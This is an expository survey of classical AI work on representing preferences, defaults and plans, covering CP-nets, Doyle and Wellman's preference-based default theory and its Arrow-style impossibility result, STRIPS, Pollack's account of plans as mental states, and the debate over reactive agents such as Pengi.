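A goal is a preference for a condition over its negation, but people also compare conditions that are not opposites, such as having bread and having cake. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a logic for such comparisons in 1963, also with everything else held equal, and Doyle and colleagues later extended their definition of goals to cover them. In the extended definition, p is desired over q if every outcome where p is true and q is false is at least as good as any outcome where q is true and p is false, provided that the two outcomes agree on all facts that p and q do not depend on. For Nora to desire bread over cake, she must like bread without cake at least as much as cake without bread, whatever the weather and whatever else is in the kitchen. Outcomes with both don't count, because they give no basis for choosing between them. A goal is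 the special case in which q is the negation of p.

These comparisons are harder to reason with than comparisons between individual outcomes, because they are not always transitive. Let t be something that is always true, such as "the shop is open or it isn't". No outcome has p without t, so the definition holds automatically and p is desired over t. By the same argument, t is desired over q. Transitivity would then imply that any p is desired over any q. Doyle and colleagues show that transitivity holds in simpler cases, for instance when the first and last conditions are single facts and no two of the three conditions depend on any of the same facts.

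Von Wright's logic allows only simple inferences. Doyle and Wellman attribute this to how it holds "everything else" equal, which depends on how the sentences are written. In their later version, the theorist directly specifies which outcomes count as otherwise alike for each comparison. This is more flexible, but the theorist must explicitly make the decision that caused trouble in the raincoat example.

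### Networks of conditional preferences

Preferences often depend on circumstances in a regular way, and a conditional preference network, or CP-net, uses this regularity to store them compactly. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, ask the user to name, for each variable, the other variables that affect what she prefers. These are its parents. She then ranks the variable's values for each combination of its parents' values, everything else being equal. One of their examples is a dinner:

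| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | fish soup if the main course is meat, vegetable soup if it is fish |
| Wine | soup | white with fish soup, red with vegetable soup |

Five short rankings cover eight possible dinners. To find the best one, a program starts with the variable that has no parents and works down, giving each variable its best value given the choices already made. Here the result is meat, fish soup and white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the same procedure gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of variables. Unlike a plain goal, a CP-net can rank outcomes that would all count as "having dinner" and can provide a next-best option when the best is unavailable.

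To compare two given dinners, a program looks for a series of changes that leads from one to the other. Each change must affect a single variable and be an improvement according to the table. If the first dinner is fish with vegetable soup and white wine, switching to red wine is an improvement because the soup is vegetable, and switching from fish to meat is another. Meat with vegetable soup and red wine is therefore better than the original dinner. In a network without cycles, one outcome is better than another exactly when such a series leads from the second to the first.

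In this network only one pair of dinners is unranked. The first dinner, meat with vegetable soup and white wine, has the wrong soup for the main course and the wrong wine for the soup. The second, fish with vegetable soup and red wine, violates only the preference for meat over fish. A preference about a parent takes priority over a preference about its child, but the network does not determine whether it outweighs two lower preferences together.

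This priority can misrepresent a user who cares more about matching than about either item. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who would also choose the meat or fish to suit the wine. Each variable is then a parent of the other, and no acyclic network can express the same preferences. This cycle is harmless, but others make the preferences inconsistent. A host might want the napkins to match the tablecloth and the tablecloth to contrast with the napkins. If both are white, changing to a blue tablecloth is an improvement, then to blue napkins, then to a white tablecloth, then to white napkins. These changes lead back to the original arrangement, so every arrangement is preferred to itself.

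Indifference causes a similar problem. A man who doesn't mind whether his belt is black or brown, but wants his shoes to match it, might make the belt the parent of the shoes. The network then ranks a black belt with brown shoes equal to a brown belt with brown shoes, because only the belt differs, even though the first combination clashes and he prefers a match. Applying the same reasoning to all four combinations produces a contradiction. He meant that he doesn't mind which matching pair he wears, and representing this requires treating belt and shoes as one variable or allowing a cycle in the network.

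Searching for a series of improvements can also take a very long time. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that deciding whether one outcome is better than another is NP-hard even without cycles, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if cycles are allowed, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof uses the problem's close similarity to planning. A preference such as "with vegetable soup, red over white" works like an action that changes white wine to red and is available only when the soup is vegetable. Comparing two outcomes then amounts to finding a plan that leads from one to the other. A designer who gives a planner a CP-net in place of a goal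 may therefore give it a second planning problem to solve.

Many applications can avoid this difficulty. To list its products in an order consistent with a customer's preferences, an online shop need only ensure that it doesn't put a worse product above a better one. Boutilier and colleagues show that a program can produce such a list quickly for networks without cycles.

A CP-net cannot express how much one variable matters compared with another. If a shopper prefers a light laptop to a heavy one and a cheap one to an expensive one, the network cannot rank a light, expensive laptop against a heavy, cheap one. McGeachie's thesis *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (2007), supervised by Doyle, adds statements such as "colour is five times as important as price". He interprets this to mean that the utility function must rise five times as fast in the direction of better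 colours as in the direction of better prices. These trade-offs require numbers again, but the user can state as few or as many trade-offs as she likes.

### Preference and normality

Craig Boutilier, one of the designers of CP-nets, had earlier objected in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* that Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal was too strict. He points out that even "thou shalt not kill" usually has exceptions, such as self-defence, so not killing would fail to be a goal under their definition. A designer could write every exception into the goal, but the result would be long and unnatural.

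Boutilier's logic ranks all possible worlds in a single preference order. I(B|A), read as "if A, then ideally B", is true when B holds in the best worlds where A holds. In one of his examples, taken from the logic of obligation, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call ahead, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. In the best worlds she buys the ticket and calls. Once it is settled that she hasn't bought it, only the worlds where she doesn't buy it matter, and in the best of those she doesn't call. Unlike a plain goal, the logic can represent what an agent should do after failing to achieve its first aim. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses CP-nets for the same kind of obligation.

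Preferences alone can still lead to foolish choices. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella likes a dry day without it best and a wet day without it least. When the sky is cloudy, the best worlds are dry ones where the umbrella stays at home, so ideally the person leaves it behind, even though clouds usually bring rain. Boutilier therefore adds a second order, which ranks worlds by how normal they are. The agent first uses this order to work out what is normally true given what it knows, then looks for the best worlds in which that is true. Here it concludes that it will rain, and in the best worlds where it rains, it has the umbrella.

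The best worlds given these beliefs are also rainy, which would make rain a goal, so Boutilier restricts goals to things the agent can control. The agent must also avoid treating things it can change as fixed. In another of his examples, a robot can adjust the thermostat in its owner's office and finds it set high, although the owner probably wants it low. If the robot took the setting as fixed, the thermostat would be high in every world it considered, and leaving it high would count as a goal. The robot should treat the setting as evidence of what the owner wants, but still consider worlds in which it changes the setting.

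If the agent has no idea whether it will rain, the two orders do not determine what it should do. An adventurous agent aims for the best possible outcome and leaves the umbrella at home. A cautious one compares the worst outcome of each action and takes the umbrella. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, calls these strategies maximax and maximin, and adopts them because his logic has no numbers to calculate expected utility with. He also recognised that treating every normal expectation as certain can be dangerous. A person who believes it is safe to run across a busy motorway is probably right, but being wrong would be so bad that they shouldn't act on that belief alone. Decision theory handles this case easily by multiplying the very large loss by its small probability. A purely qualitative theory needs another way to compare how unlikely an outcome is with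 how bad it would be.

Doyle and Wellman contrast the two approaches as "all else being equal" and "all else being normal". Their own statements hold in every context, so an agent can rely on them in unusual circumstances, but few everyday aims meet that standard. Boutilier's statements are closer to how people talk, but new information can overturn them. Even irrelevant information can block a conclusion. If it starts to rain, the logic no longer implies that Arabella shouldn't call, because it doesn't rule out the possibility that rain matters. Boutilier restores the conclusion with a method from default reasoning that assumes each world is as good as the stated preferences allow.

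### Preferences in agent programs

Programming languages for BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents have mostly represented desires as plain goals. Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, found that none of the main languages included preferences. Preferences matter when a goal leaves details open, such as "order a meal" without specifying which meal. Agents written in AgentSpeak(L), a widely used BDI language, normally take the first option that fits.

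Mohajeriparizi and colleagues give such an agent conditional preferences that can depend on its current beliefs. Their example agent prefers fish if it is at a French restaurant and meat if it is at an Italian one, and its preferences about soup and wine are like those in the dinner network. When it is at the French restaurant and is told only to order something, it considers all eight possible meals and chooses fish with vegetable soup and red wine. If it is told at home to order a meal with meat, it goes to the Italian restaurant.

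The program looks for a meal to which no other available meal is directly preferred, checking each pair against each preference statement. This avoids the hard problem of comparing arbitrary outcomes. The check is enough if every combination is available, because any meal that is not the best can be improved in one step, but it can fail if some combinations are missing. Suppose a kitchen offers only vegetable soup with white wine or fish soup with red, and the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable, white wine with fish soup, and red with vegetable. The second option is better, but proving this requires comparing both options with vegetable soup and red wine, which is not on offer. The program would find no direct preference between the two available meals and might order the worse one.

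Other recent work returns to numerical preferences. In answer set programming, a solver finds sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy a program's rules. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) ranks these sets using conditional preferences, each with a whole-number weight. In its example, Mary and Ada would like to spend Saturday evening at the cinema, while Bob prefers pizza. Weights can settle conflicts that CP-nets leave open, but someone has to choose the weights.

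All these methods help an agent decide which outcome to aim for. They do not determine how long the agent in the restaurant should keep trying to order the fish if the waiter never comes, because that depends on commitment, which Wellman and Doyle left out of their definition of a goal.

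## Rules of reasoning as preferences and intentions

The preferences and goals discussed so far mostly concern the world outside the agent, such as what it eats or when it retires. Doyle also applied the idea of preference to the conclusions an agent draws, and this produced the most definite results of rational psychology. He started from the reason maintenance system, a program he first designed in 1976 that records the reasons for its conclusions.

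### Keeping conclusions in line with reasons

A reason maintenance system labels each item an agent might hold, such as a belief or an intention, as "in" (currently held) or "out" (not held). If "the shop is open" is out, the agent doesn't necessarily believe that the shop is shut. As Doyle explains in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (1994), each reason has the form

A without B gives c

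where A and B are sets of items. The reason is valid when everything in A is in and everything in B is out. The system looks for labels that meet two conditions:

- Stability: an item is in if and only if at least one of the reasons for it is valid.
- Groundedness: every item that is in has a non-circular argument made of valid reasons.

Suppose Nora's system contains four reasons:

1. Nothing (no conditions) gives "it is a weekday".
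2. "It is a weekday" without "it is a holiday" gives "the shop is open".
3. "The shop is open" gives "the shop's lights are on".
4. "The shop's lights are on" gives "the shop is open".

There is no reason for "it is a holiday", so it is out. Reason 1 is always valid, so "it is a weekday" is in. That makes reason 2 valid, so "the shop is open" is in. Reason 3 is then valid too, so the statement about the lights is also in.

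Nora now learns that it is a holiday, and the system adds that item with an unconditional reason, which makes Reason 2 invalid. Two sets of labels are stable. The beliefs about the open shop and the lights are both labelled "out" in the first set and both labelled "in" in the second, where each is the only support for the other. Groundedness excludes the second set because this support is circular, so Nora gives up both beliefs.

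Harman and others objected that people forget their reasons for most of what they believe. Doyle responded by letting a theorist treat some items as given, and by defining a weaker condition, local groundedness, which requires only an immediate reason for each item. The circular set meets this condition, so a designer who relaxes groundedness to make an agent more human also lets it keep beliefs that have lost their outside support.

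### Three objections to a logical encoding

In 1978 Doyle and McDermott translated such reasons into a nonmonotonic logic. The rule that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird, without the belief that Tweety doesn't fly, became

b ∧ ¬L¬f → f

where b means that Tweety is a bird, f that Tweety flies, and L that something is provable. Doyle later called such encodings misleading and accepted much of the responsibility for them.

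Doyle's first objection to nonmonotonic logics is that they turn a quick check into a hard or impossible one, even though defaults were supposed to save effort. The reason maintenance system only looks up whether "Tweety doesn't fly" is out, but the logic requires showing that no proof of it exists. Etherington (1987), in *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*, described nonmonotonic formalisms as "not even semidecidable", which means that no program can be sure of eventually confirming every conclusion that follows. Selman and Kautz (1990) proposed looking for restricted kinds of default that permit efficient computation, or for fast approximate systems that don't check the consistency of everything at once. Doyle's approach doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Looking up a label is easy, but finding a whole set of labels may take a search, and Doyle (1985), in *Reasoned Assumptions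 and Pareto Optimality*, noted that some grounded states are uncomputable.

The encodings also fail under inconsistency, because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Real reasoners may need a long time to remove a contradiction and must keep acting sensibly in the meantime. In a reason maintenance system, an item and its negation are two separate items, and both can be in without affecting unrelated items.

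Finally, the encodings treat every attitude as a belief. Nora might have a reason to intend to buy flour if she intends to bake and does not intend to borrow some. Some theorists interpret a default as a statement that its conclusion is very probable given its premises, but forming an intention is different from judging something probable. Requirements of consistency are similarly limited, because it can be reasonable to have conflicting desires.

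These objections apply only to using provability to represent what an agent holds, and Doyle still credits the logical theories with attracting many researchers to the subject. In 1981 he had tried to design a logic closer to his program, but he found dozens of possible schemes, many suited to some special purpose. That persuaded him to classify the schemes instead of choosing one.

### A default as an intention and a preference

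Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, reads each rule in two ways. Let S be the set of items the agent holds. As an intention, the reason r, "A without B gives C", permits these states:

I(r) = {S : if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then C ⊆ S}

This is a conditional intention to draw the conclusions in C. It is constitutive, in Doyle's terms, because it concerns the agent's own makeup. A state is admissible if every reason in it permits that state.

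A rule's intention captures only part of its meaning. Suppose Bill is an accountant, which suggests that he is mild, but also a member of the Hell's Angels motorcycle club, which suggests that he is rough. The rules "without 'rough' gives 'mild'" and "without 'mild' gives 'rough'" both permit exactly the states that contain at least one of the two items, so they are identical as intentions, even though they recommend opposite assumptions.

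Doyle therefore adds a preference. Among permitted states that contain everything in A, the agent prefers those with nothing from B to those with something from B. Under the first rule, the agent then prefers the state with only "mild" to either the state with only "rough" or the state with both "mild" and "rough". Under the other rule, it prefers the state with only "rough" to the other two. In 1994 Doyle proved that the intention and preference together uniquely determine A, B and C for every reason that restricts the agent at all.

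An agent may have good reason for such a preference. In *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, Doyle (1989) holds that an assumption is worth making if the expected utility of holding it exceeds that of not holding it. Doyle's example is a commuter who packs the car each morning without first checking that it works. Suppose packing and starting the car takes 2 minutes, a full check takes 60, and the car works with probability 0.95. If the commuter assumes that it works, the expected time is 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 minutes, because only a broken car needs checking. Checking first takes at least 60 minutes every day. The commuter need not do this calculation, since a designer can do it once when writing the rule.

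High probability is not enough to make an assumption worthwhile, because most logical truths are certain but useless. High utility isn't enough either, because ignoring probability is wishful thinking. Even weighing the two together can favour an assumption that is probably false. Doyle describes a castaway who should believe every morning that rescue will come that day, because people who despair die sooner. This follows from his definition, but makes the definition risky for a machine that reports its beliefs to people who would want to know how likely a rescue is.

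### How acceptable states become Pareto optimal

If each reason carries its own preference, a mind containing many reasons resembles a group making a joint decision. Economists call a group's choice Pareto optimal when no other available choice would satisfy one member better without satisfying another less. In Doyle's example, each guest at a party has one condition on the invitations, of the form "if we invite the As and don't invite the Bs, we should invite the Cs", and cares only about whether the final list meets it. The Pareto optimal lists are exactly those that meet every guest's condition. These lists correspond to the admissible states.

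Inviting everybody meets all the conditions, because the Cs are then always on the list. If a list fails some guest's condition, switching to the full list pleases that guest and disappoints nobody, so the original list was not Pareto optimal. If a list already meets every condition, no change can improve it for anyone. The Pareto optimal lists are therefore exactly those that meet every condition, but this result depends on the fact that these conditions can always be met together.

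Doyle proved that, when valid reasons are preferred to defeated ones, every grounded state is Pareto optimal among the grounded states that start from the same given items. If another grounded state kept all the valid reasons of the first and added one more, it would also contain every conclusion in the first, because each conclusion comes from the given items or a valid reason. But Doyle had also shown that one grounded state never strictly contains another, so the two states would have to be the same. A grounded state therefore makes as many assumptions as it can, in the sense that using another reason would mean giving up one already in use.

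Doyle left open whether every Pareto optimal state is grounded. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a grounded state exists. For example, there is none if Nora assumes that the bus is running unless she assumes the tram is, that the tram is running unless she assumes the train is, and that the train is running unless she assumes the bus is. If "bus" is in, "train" is out, so "tram" is in, and "bus" must be out. If "bus" is out, "train" is in, so "tram" is out, and "bus" must be in.

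### When defaults conflict

Richard Nixon, the American president, was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't. Written as reasons, the two defaults are "'Quaker' without 'not a pacifist' gives 'pacifist'" and "'Republican' without 'pacifist' gives 'not a pacifist'". There are two grounded states, one with each conclusion. Both are Pareto optimal, because moving from either to the other satisfies one preference but stops satisfying the other. Giving priority to the more specific rule doesn't decide between them, since neither group is part of the other.

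A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon, while a credulous one adopts one of the two possible conclusions. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, argue that neither policy is always rational. In one example, a hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, and has to choose between nearby hay and distant apples. If it refuses to settle the conflict, it starves. But a parent who finds two children fighting, each blaming the other, should not just pick one to believe. Doyle adds the case of a doctor who knows that a patient has one of several diseases, and that the treatment for each would harm a patient who had another. The doctor should wait if the patient will probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, but should guess if the patient will probably die without treatment.

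### The impossibility theorem

A universal theory of defaults would need a method for settling such conflicts as they arise. Doyle and Wellman treat each default, or each broader criterion such as specificity, as an order over possible states of belief. They then look for a policy that combines any collection of these orders into one. They ask for five properties, adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting:

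1. Collective rationality: the policy accepts any reflexive and transitive orders, including ones with gaps, and produces another such order.
2. Pareto principle: if at least one criterion ranks x above y and none ranks y above x, the combined order ranks x above y.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the combined order ranks x and y depends only on how the criteria rank x and y.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no single criterion whose strict rankings always prevail, whatever the others are.
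5. Conflict resolution: if any criterion compares x and y, so does the combined order, although it may rank them equal.

With at least three possible states and a finite number of criteria, no policy has all five properties.

A standard version of Arrow's proof shows how a dictator emerges. Call a group of criteria decisive if the combined order ranks one state above another whenever the whole group does. By the Pareto principle, all the criteria together are decisive. Take any decisive group with more than one member, split it into two parts, G and H, and suppose the rankings are:

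| Criteria | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | x | y | z |
| H | y | z | x |
| All others | z | x | y |

G and H both rank y above z, so the combined order does too. By conflict resolution, it must also compare x and z. If it puts x above z, it matches G's ranking and contradicts all the other criteria. If it doesn't, z is at least as good as x, so by transitivity y is above x, and only H ranks them that way. In either case, a smaller group has determined the order of one pair of states against all the other criteria. Independence and the Pareto principle extend this power to every other pair, which makes the smaller group decisive. Repeating the argument leaves one decisive criterion, a dictator.

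Majority voting fails on the same table. If each row is one criterion, two of the three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x.

Doyle and Wellman also show that limiting the orders to those produced by default rules doesn't avoid the problem. They interpret each default as a ranking of states with three levels. The best states are those where the rule doesn't apply or the agent has drawn its conclusion, the second-best are those where the agent believes there is an exception, and the worst are those where the rule applies but the agent hasn't drawn the conclusion. Six suitable defaults can produce all six strict rankings of three states.

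The three levels are essential, however. The party guests divide lists only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, so counting how many guests each list satisfies is enough to rank them. This ranking is always transitive, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares any two lists without reference to a third, but it gives a trivial default as much weight as an important one.

### Ways around the theorem

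A designer can avoid this problem by adding up weighted scores if each criterion measures how much better one state is than another, on a scale comparable with the other criteria. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers would want to supply a number for every state, although a system might learn useful numbers from experience.

A designer can also accept a dictator. Many existing theories rank their criteria in a fixed order of priority and use a lower one only where those above it are indifferent. This works for conflicts the designer has foreseen, but the lower criteria can never outweigh a higher one, even if they all give the same ranking. Restricting each dictator to its own area causes a different problem, discovered by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose one criterion decides that a ranks above b, another decides that c ranks above d, and all the criteria rank b above c and d above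 a. Following both decisions and the unanimous rankings produces a cycle.

Without independence, misstating a criterion's preferences could produce a result that ranks higher on its real ones. Choosing only a set of best states, instead of ranking all of them, hardly helps, because similar impossibility results apply.

Leaving selected conflicts unresolved seems the most reasonable option. An agent can leave Nixon's views undecided if nothing depends on them, and look for more evidence if something does. Doyle and Wellman conclude that settling even simple conflicts requires empirical information about which resolution is best, which a general rule for combining preferences cannot provide. The doctor's choice, for example, depends on the patient's prognosis.

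### Whether the words keep their meaning

Doyle defines his terms by their roles, so "preference" and "intention" may not mean the same thing here as in a theory of action.

"Preference" keeps its formal meaning, so results such as Arrow's apply without change. But these preferences rank the agent's own states, and each belongs to a single reason, so the agent as a whole may have no preference about what to conclude about Nixon. Each preference ranks states by whether its reason is valid, not by whether the agent holds the conclusion. Doyle calls this the "self-interested" interpretation. A guest with this kind of preference would want Carol invited because of his own argument, and wouldn't count it as a success if she was invited for another reason. But someone who assumes that the car works usually cares about getting to work, whichever rule led to the assumption.

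Doyle's use of "intention" departs further from the ordinary meaning than his use of "preference" does. His constitutive intentions resemble ordinary ones in that an agent must be able to satisfy them all together, whereas its desires may conflict. But Nora can intend to leave at five and still be at home at six, while an agent cannot violate a constitutive intention, because a state that violates it is not one of the agent's possible states. Such an intention is more like a law governing the agent than a decision. It also relates items held at the same moment, so there is no period during which the agent could waver. In the flour example, the rule is an intention only in Doyle's sense, but the conclusion it produces is an ordinary intention, which Nora may forget or abandon on the way to the shop.

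## Plans as recipes, programs and states of mind

If Nora intends to buy flour, she also needs some idea of how to get it. AI researchers call such an idea a plan. Doyle noted that they also used "plan" to mean an intention, and that programmers often described procedures as plans. These uses need separating, because someone can know how to rob a bank without planning to rob one. A recipe is a known way of achieving something, whether or not anyone means to follow it, and most of what AI researchers call plans are recipes. A plan in the stricter sense also includes the beliefs and intentions of an agent who has adopted the recipe.

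### Recipes as sequences of actions

The classic formal recipe comes from STRIPS, a program that planned for Shakey, a robot that moved boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe each situation by a set of logical sentences called a world model. An operator represents something the robot can do. It has preconditions, which must hold before the robot acts, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. Two operators are enough for a small example:

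| Operator | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | robot at x | robot at x | robot at y |
| Push the box from x to y | robot at x, box at x | robot at x, box at x | robot at y, box at y |

Suppose the robot is at a, the box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c. STRIPS looks for an operator that would reduce the difference between the present world model and the goal. Pushing the box from b to c would do so, but this requires the robot to be at b, so the robot must go there first. The resulting recipe is to go from a to b and then push the box from b to c. Applying the lists in order confirms that it works:

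1. At the start, the robot is at a and the box is at b.
2. After the first action, the robot and the box are both at b.
3. After the second, they are both at c.

The robot's arrival at b was a means to the goal. Its arrival at c was only a side effect, but the push operator adds it just as it adds the new position of the box. If someone later moves the robot away from c, nothing has gone wrong, but if someone moves the box, the robot has more work to do. A designer can tell intended changes from side effects by tracing which facts the goal and the later preconditions require, but the operators themselves do not mark the difference.

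### Partial orders, hierarchies and policies

A sequence often fixes the order of actions more than it needs to. Suppose Nora wants to buy bread and post a letter. She must pick up her purse before buying the bread and stamp the letter before posting it. These four actions have 24 possible orders, of which six meet both conditions. A partially ordered plan records only the two conditions, so Nora can choose among the six orders as she goes.

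A hierarchical plan describes the same activity at several levels of detail. Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH combined hierarchy with partial order to guide an apprentice through a task. According to *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, NOAH gave the apprentice a general instruction and asked whether the step was done. If not, it gave more detailed instructions. The apprentice could also ask why a step was necessary, and NOAH would list the tasks related to it. A hierarchy can therefore preserve some information about the purposes of steps that a bare sequence loses.

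A policy assigns an action to every possible state. For the robot, a policy might be to stop if the box is at c, push the box to c if the robot is beside it, and otherwise go to the box. As *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains, the agent decides what to do after each step instead of generating a sequence of actions in advance. The robot can therefore carry on even if someone moves the box halfway through. The computer scientist Marcel Schoppers called such policies universal plans.

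### Predicting what a recipe will do

Before STRIPS, Cordell Green had built a planner that represented actions entirely in logic. In Green's system, every fact includes a term for the situation in which it holds. An axiom might state that if the robot is at x in situation s, it is at y in the situation that results from going from x to y. It does not follow that the box has stayed where it was. That requires another axiom:

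If an object u is at x in situation s, then u is still at x after the robot goes from y to z.

The designer needs similar axioms for the colour of the box, the state of the doors and everything else that going somewhere doesn't change. With ten actions and fifty kinds of fact, the designer could need nearly five hundred such axioms, and the planner may have to use them after every step. This is the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by calculating the new world model outside the logic, assuming that every fact stays true unless the operator deletes it.

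The assumption gives the right result only if the lists include every change. If a cup is standing on the box, pushing the box also moves the cup, but the operator above leaves the cup at b. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with some of these indirect effects by recording which facts depend on others. For example, if "the two boxes are next to each other" was derived from the boxes' positions, STRIPS discards that fact when either position changes. This would help with the cup only if the designer had made its position depend on the box's position.

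The qualification problem, which McCarthy named, is that nobody can list all of an action's preconditions. The robot cannot push the box if someone has nailed it to the floor, if a wheel has jammed, or if a person is leaning on the other side. A default can let the agent assume that nothing unusual is in the way, but the agent still has to notice when the assumption is false.

Shakey's designers relied partly on checking. The program that supervised the robot's movements assumed that each one had succeeded to within a small error, and used a camera to find the robot's true position once the accumulated error became large enough. *Intentions in Means-End Planning* (1992) goes further and proposes removing preconditions from descriptions of actions. Agents would instead represent intentions explicitly, reason about the results of actions in the current situation, and recover well from failures.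 This approach is sensible for pushing boxes, but an agent also needs to predict failure when it cannot undo the damage.

### Having a plan that cannot work

A recipe that rests on a false belief may have no chance of success, but the person following it still has a plan. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, Pollack gives the example of wanting to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling. Pollack believes that Kathy is in hospital, so she plans to look up the hospital's number, call, ask for Kathy's room, and ask how she is. She doesn't know that Kathy has already gone home.

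Pollack builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between a plan as an abstract structure and a plan as a state of mind. In her definition, an agent has a plan to do β by performing a set of acts Π if the agent:

1. believes that she can perform each act in Π;
2. believes that performing them will result in her doing β;
3. believes that each act plays a role in the plan;
4. intends to perform each act;
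5. intends to perform them as a way of doing β;
6. intends each act to play its role.

An act can play a role by generating another act, meaning the agent does the second by doing the first. Saying "How are you doing?" to Kathy generates asking how she feels. An act can also enable another by creating the conditions for it. For example, finding the hospital's number enables calling the hospital.

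The last two conditions supply what STRIPS leaves out. Pollack may expect her call to keep a hospital phone line busy, but this plays no role in finding out about Kathy, so she can have the plan without intending to keep the line busy.

The definition also has a practical use. Earlier programs for answering questions assumed that the person asking had the same beliefs about actions as the program. Pollack built a small system called SPIRIT, which answers questions about computer mail without making this assumption. Suppose a user wants to stop Tom from reading her mail file and asks how to let only faculty members read it. The most helpful answer depends on which of her beliefs is wrong:

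| Mistaken belief | Helpful answer |
|---|---|
| She can restrict the file to faculty members | No such setting exists, but moving the file to a password-protected directory would keep Tom out |
| The restriction would keep Tom out | This is the command, but Tom is the system manager, so file permissions do not apply to him |

She could also be wrong about both. In each case, the person answering can understand her plan and see that it will fail. But if someone wants to talk to Kathy and asks how to stand on his head, the person answering can't tell how he thinks the two are connected, and Pollack thinks a reasonable reply is "Huh?"

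Some of the definition's conditions are doubtful. The second seems to require Nora to believe that she will succeed, but she can plan to buy bread while suspecting that the shop has sold out. Pollack also leaves out commitment over time, on the grounds that a question-answering system can usually ignore it. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, add that researchers had said little about what it means to decompose one act into others. This gap in the account of recipes also affects Pollack's definition, because the agent's beliefs and intentions are about a recipe.

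### The case against executing plans

A person who has adopted a recipe still has to use it. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, argued that planning researchers had wrongly treated this as a mechanical process, like running a computer program. They had four objections:

- Constructing such plans is computationally intractable.
- Other agents and events change the world in ways the planner cannot foresee.
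- A simple executor cannot fill in missing details, so the plan has to contain far too many.
- The executor must find the object that each symbol stands for, which can be hard even for a person looking for a suitcase at an airport.

Agre and Chapman's main example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, which three people who did not know the area followed successfully. They had to cross Essex Street, which had no sign at that point. The directions did not mention a fence that forced a short detour, or explain that a driveway did not count as "the first right". The three people worked these things out when they got there. Agre and Chapman conclude that a plan is more like a communication than a program, and is one of the resources a person uses in continually deciding what to do. They think this is also true of plans people make for themselves. Agre (1988), in *The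 Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, similarly complains that computational theories had given improvisation only a peripheral role.

Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. She also argues that people often identify their goal only after they have begun to act, and then describe their earlier actions as if they had been pursuing it all along. One of her cases comes from Thomas Gladwin's study of navigation. European navigators work out a course and then follow it, but according to Gladwin, navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, do no planning, "unless the intention to proceed to a particular island can be considered a plan". That exception limits the argument considerably, because the navigators still intend to reach the island even though they have no detailed recipe for getting there.

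Agre and Chapman's program Pengi showed how much an agent could do without a recipe. It played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position, no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can kick a cube sideways into another cube, which stops it, and then kick it down at the bee. A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the side of the cube, kick it, go to the top, and kick it again. It would then have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had moved the cubes.

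Pengi instead looks for visual patterns that suggest an action at each moment. It may perform the same four actions, but it makes the last kick because the cube is now in line with the bee, regardless of what came before. Pengi also uses descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing" rather than giving each bee a permanent name, so it does not have to work out which bee a name refers to.

### The planners' reply

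Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, treated Pengi as an approximation to a policy and argued that policies are usually too large to store. With n independent yes-or-no sensors, an agent can face 2ⁿ situations. If it only has to decide whether to act in each one, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies. Three sensors allow 256 policies, and twenty allow a number more than 300,000 digits long.

Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store these policies. There are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) different circuits with g logic gates. For every policy to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as policies. That takes about 31,000 gates for twenty sensors and about 20 million for thirty, so the number of gates grows roughly exponentially with the number of sensors.

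The counting argument shows that most policies are too large, but a useful policy may be unusually simple. The robot's policy for moving the box, for instance, is equally short whether the building has three rooms or three hundred. Ginsberg accepted that this was possible in principle but asked why anyone should expect it in general. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program similar to Pengi that solves this problem efficiently.

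Ginsberg's other example is harder to answer. Someone is trying to stack two blocks, but a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on whose baby it is, and a designer is unlikely to have included that in a policy. Someone who stops to think can use such facts without having prepared for them.

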